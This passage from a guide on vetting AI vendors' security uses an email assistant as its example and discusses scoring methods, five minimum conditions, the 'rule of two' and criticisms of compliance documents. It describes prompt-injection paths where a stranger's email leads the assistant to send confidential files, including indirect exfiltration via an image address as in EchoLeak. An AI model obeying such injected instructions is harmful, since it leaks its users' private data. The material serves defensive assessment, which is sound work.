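Vendor A scores higher overall, but a single email that gets past its detector could make the assistant send confidential files to a stranger. Vendor A's good reporting channel would help the buyer only after the files had been sent.

Huang and colleagues had the same problem when they assessed KServe, an open-source program for running AI models. They rated how feasible each of 54 attack techniques from the ATLAS database would be, multiplied each rating by a fixed value for the harm, and added up the results to get a total of 198. When they recalculated it as though eight controls had the top score, the total fell to 184. But the 19 techniques with the worst feasibility rating kept that rating, because the eight controls weren't the main defences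 against them. Someone who saw only the total would have thought that KServe's most serious weaknesses had shrunk.

The scores are also imprecise. Two assessors who examined the same files for two projects gave identical scores in 60% of cases, and all but one of their 30 scores were within one point of each other. The exception was vulnerability scanning at KServe, which one assessor scored 0 and the other scored 2. A difference of two or three points between vendors' totals may be due to who assessed them.

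Huang and colleagues gave all five projects they examined 0 for threat modelling in their main scoring. They looked only at the projects' public files and counted missing evidence as 0. This rule makes assessments easier to repeat, but they acknowledge that it can understate security work a project keeps private. A buyer who can question the vendor's engineers should leave the score blank until the engineers have answered.

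### Minimum conditions and three decisions

Instead of adding up a total score, an assessor can use a short list of conditions that no strength elsewhere can offset. Huang and colleagues rate individual attacks this way. If a main defence against an attack is absent, the attack gets the worst rating, whatever else the project does well. Where several measures can do the same job, they count the strongest one, so a project doesn't lose points for choosing one good measure over another.

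For the email assistant, five conditions would cover the most important points:

1. The vendor can name the model and version, and has tested the product since either last changed.
2. An engineer can follow a stranger's email through the product, using a dated threat model or equivalent notes.
3. Every route from outside content to serious harm has a control that works even if the model obeys the attacker.
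4. The vendor can show at least one weakness that it found, fixed and tested again, or explain convincingly why there is none.
5. Customers can report a prompt injection to somebody who will act on it.

When Huang and colleagues tried a stricter version that treated every control as essential, all five projects got the worst possible total, both before and after the improvements. A buyer with 40 minimum conditions would similarly reject almost every vendor and learn nothing about which were better. Mannepalli (2025), in *Maturing Your AI Vendor Security Assessment Process*, recommends asking each vendor only a handful of questions whose answers could change the decision to buy.

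The conditions should be stricter where more is at stake. The Health Sector Coordinating Council sorts AI products into four levels. Low-impact products include email autocomplete, and medium-impact ones support people who review every output. High-impact products substantially influence important decisions, for example by automatically denying insurance claims, and critical ones may control a device such as an insulin pump. The council doesn't link the five conditions to these levels, but a buyer could require only the first and last for low-impact products and all five for the rest.

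Its levels mainly describe the harm from mistakes, so the buyer should also consider what an attacker could do. The council lists meeting schedulers as low-impact, but one that reads invitations from strangers and can see the whole company's calendars belongs at a higher level.

The buyer can then make one of three decisions:

- Accept the product if it meets every condition for its level. The vendor may still have weaknesses, and the buyer should record them for the next review.
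- Accept it with limits if it fails a condition but the buyer can prevent the resulting harm. The limits should name the missing item and set a date for the vendor to supply it.
- Refuse it if serious harm remains possible and the limits that would prevent it would also make the product useless. The buyer should also refuse if the vendor knowingly gave a false answer, because the rest of the assessment depends on its answers.

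The "rule of two" is a convenient guide for the middle decision. It allows an agent at most two of the three features in Willison's warning: outside content, private data and a way to get data out. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, describes the rule and also counts the ability to make important internal changes as the third feature. Under this rule, an email assistant that reads strangers' messages and private mailboxes must not send anything, but it could send mail if the buyer lets it read only internal mail.

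The rule is simple enough for a small buyer to apply without the vendor's help, but the buyer has to count indirect ways for data to get out, such as the image address in EchoLeak.

Suppose the email assistant's vendor meets every condition except the third, because the program sends messages without approval. The buyer can remove the permission to send, accept the product for six months and reassess it when the vendor has built an approval step. If the buyer needs the assistant to answer customers unattended, it can't do that without permission to send, so the buyer should refuse the product.

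### Three criticisms of warning signs

#### Vendors learn to produce the documents

Once buyers start rejecting vendors for lacking a document, weak vendors will get one. Suppose the share of weak vendors without the document falls from 70% to 15%, while 10% of sound vendors still lack it. If a buyer initially gives a vendor a 50% chance of being sound, the document's absence then lowers that chance only to 40%, and its presence raises it only to 51%. The document has become almost useless as evidence.

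*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (IANS, 2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain security certificates, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and of sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that an investigation by anonymous former customers found 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports nearly identical. According to Inc., Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. If the count is right, a buyer could have learned very little about any one of those companies from its report, whichever explanation is true.

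Ordinary questionnaires have a milder form of the same problem. Trout and colleagues write that companies applying for insurance often answer them incorrectly, through misunderstanding or on purpose. The researchers prefer certification and regular technical tests, though some of them work for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit if buyers agreed.

This criticism is right about documents but applies less to checks that the vendor can't prepare for. A vendor can buy a threat model, but it doesn't know which row the buyer will ask an engineer to trace. Buyers should also vary their questions from year to year. The third condition is the most durable, because a vendor that adds a working approval step just to meet it has still made the product safer.

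#### Small vendors pay more

Even harmless requests can burden a company with ten employees. In interviews for *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of small and medium-sized Danish software companies, participants said that audits were costly and that long questionnaires took up a lot of staff time, particularly when several customers sent similar but not identical ones. A buyer that mistakes polished answers for security will favour large vendors, which have compliance departments to write such answers.

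Buyers can solve this by being flexible about the form of the evidence. A small vendor can meet the second condition with a photo of a whiteboard and the fourth with one well-documented ticket. Buyers can also accept answers the vendor has already written for someone else, and ask only about what those answers leave out.

A vendor's small size doesn't excuse an assistant that can send confidential files to a stranger, since the buyer loses the same files whatever the vendor's size. If a small vendor needs time to build a missing control, accepting the product with limits is fairer than ignoring the gap or rejecting the vendor outright.

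#### No data yet link the answers to incidents

The most serious criticism is that the weights are guesses. No published study seems to have compared AI vendors' answers about threat modelling or attack tests with what later happened to their products. Trout and colleagues describe data on AI losses as scarce. Insurers don't yet have reliable tables of how often AI agents fail, and the technology is changing so fast that such tables would soon be outdated.

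The closest research is on ordinary cybersecurity. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched companies' questionnaire answers on 12 types of control with US insurance records going back to 2010. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that, in a later round of this research, companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. Each additional 25% of computers with intrusion-detection software was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the analysis covered thousands of organisations, and that how well a company implements a control now matters more than whether it has one.

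These results support asking for working records rather than yes-or-no answers. They also suggest expecting only a modest difference in incidents. If 100 of every 1,000 companies without rehearsals had a serious event, a 13% reduction would mean 87 of every 1,000 companies with them. Incidents depend heavily on luck and attackers' choices, so an absence that is strong evidence about a vendor's habits may be much weaker evidence about whether an incident will follow.

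A correlation also doesn't show that the control prevented the incidents. *Risky Business* (2019) found that weaknesses visible from outside a company's network correlated with security incidents, and suggested that both came from a general lack of security maturity. A common cause like this makes an absence informative, but it also means a vendor doesn't necessarily become safer by supplying the missing item. If the email assistant's vendor writes its first threat model because a buyer insisted, the buyer should check whether the next release changes as a result.

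Buyers can help replace the guesses by recording each vendor's answers and any later incidents, including those at vendors they rejected. One company will never have enough cases, but an industry group or insurer could combine them. Trout and colleagues recommend a shared incident database for insurers. Until such data exist, a refusal is easiest to defend when it rests on the third condition, because the buyer doesn't need statistics about vendors to see that an AI could send out the company's files by obeying a single email.
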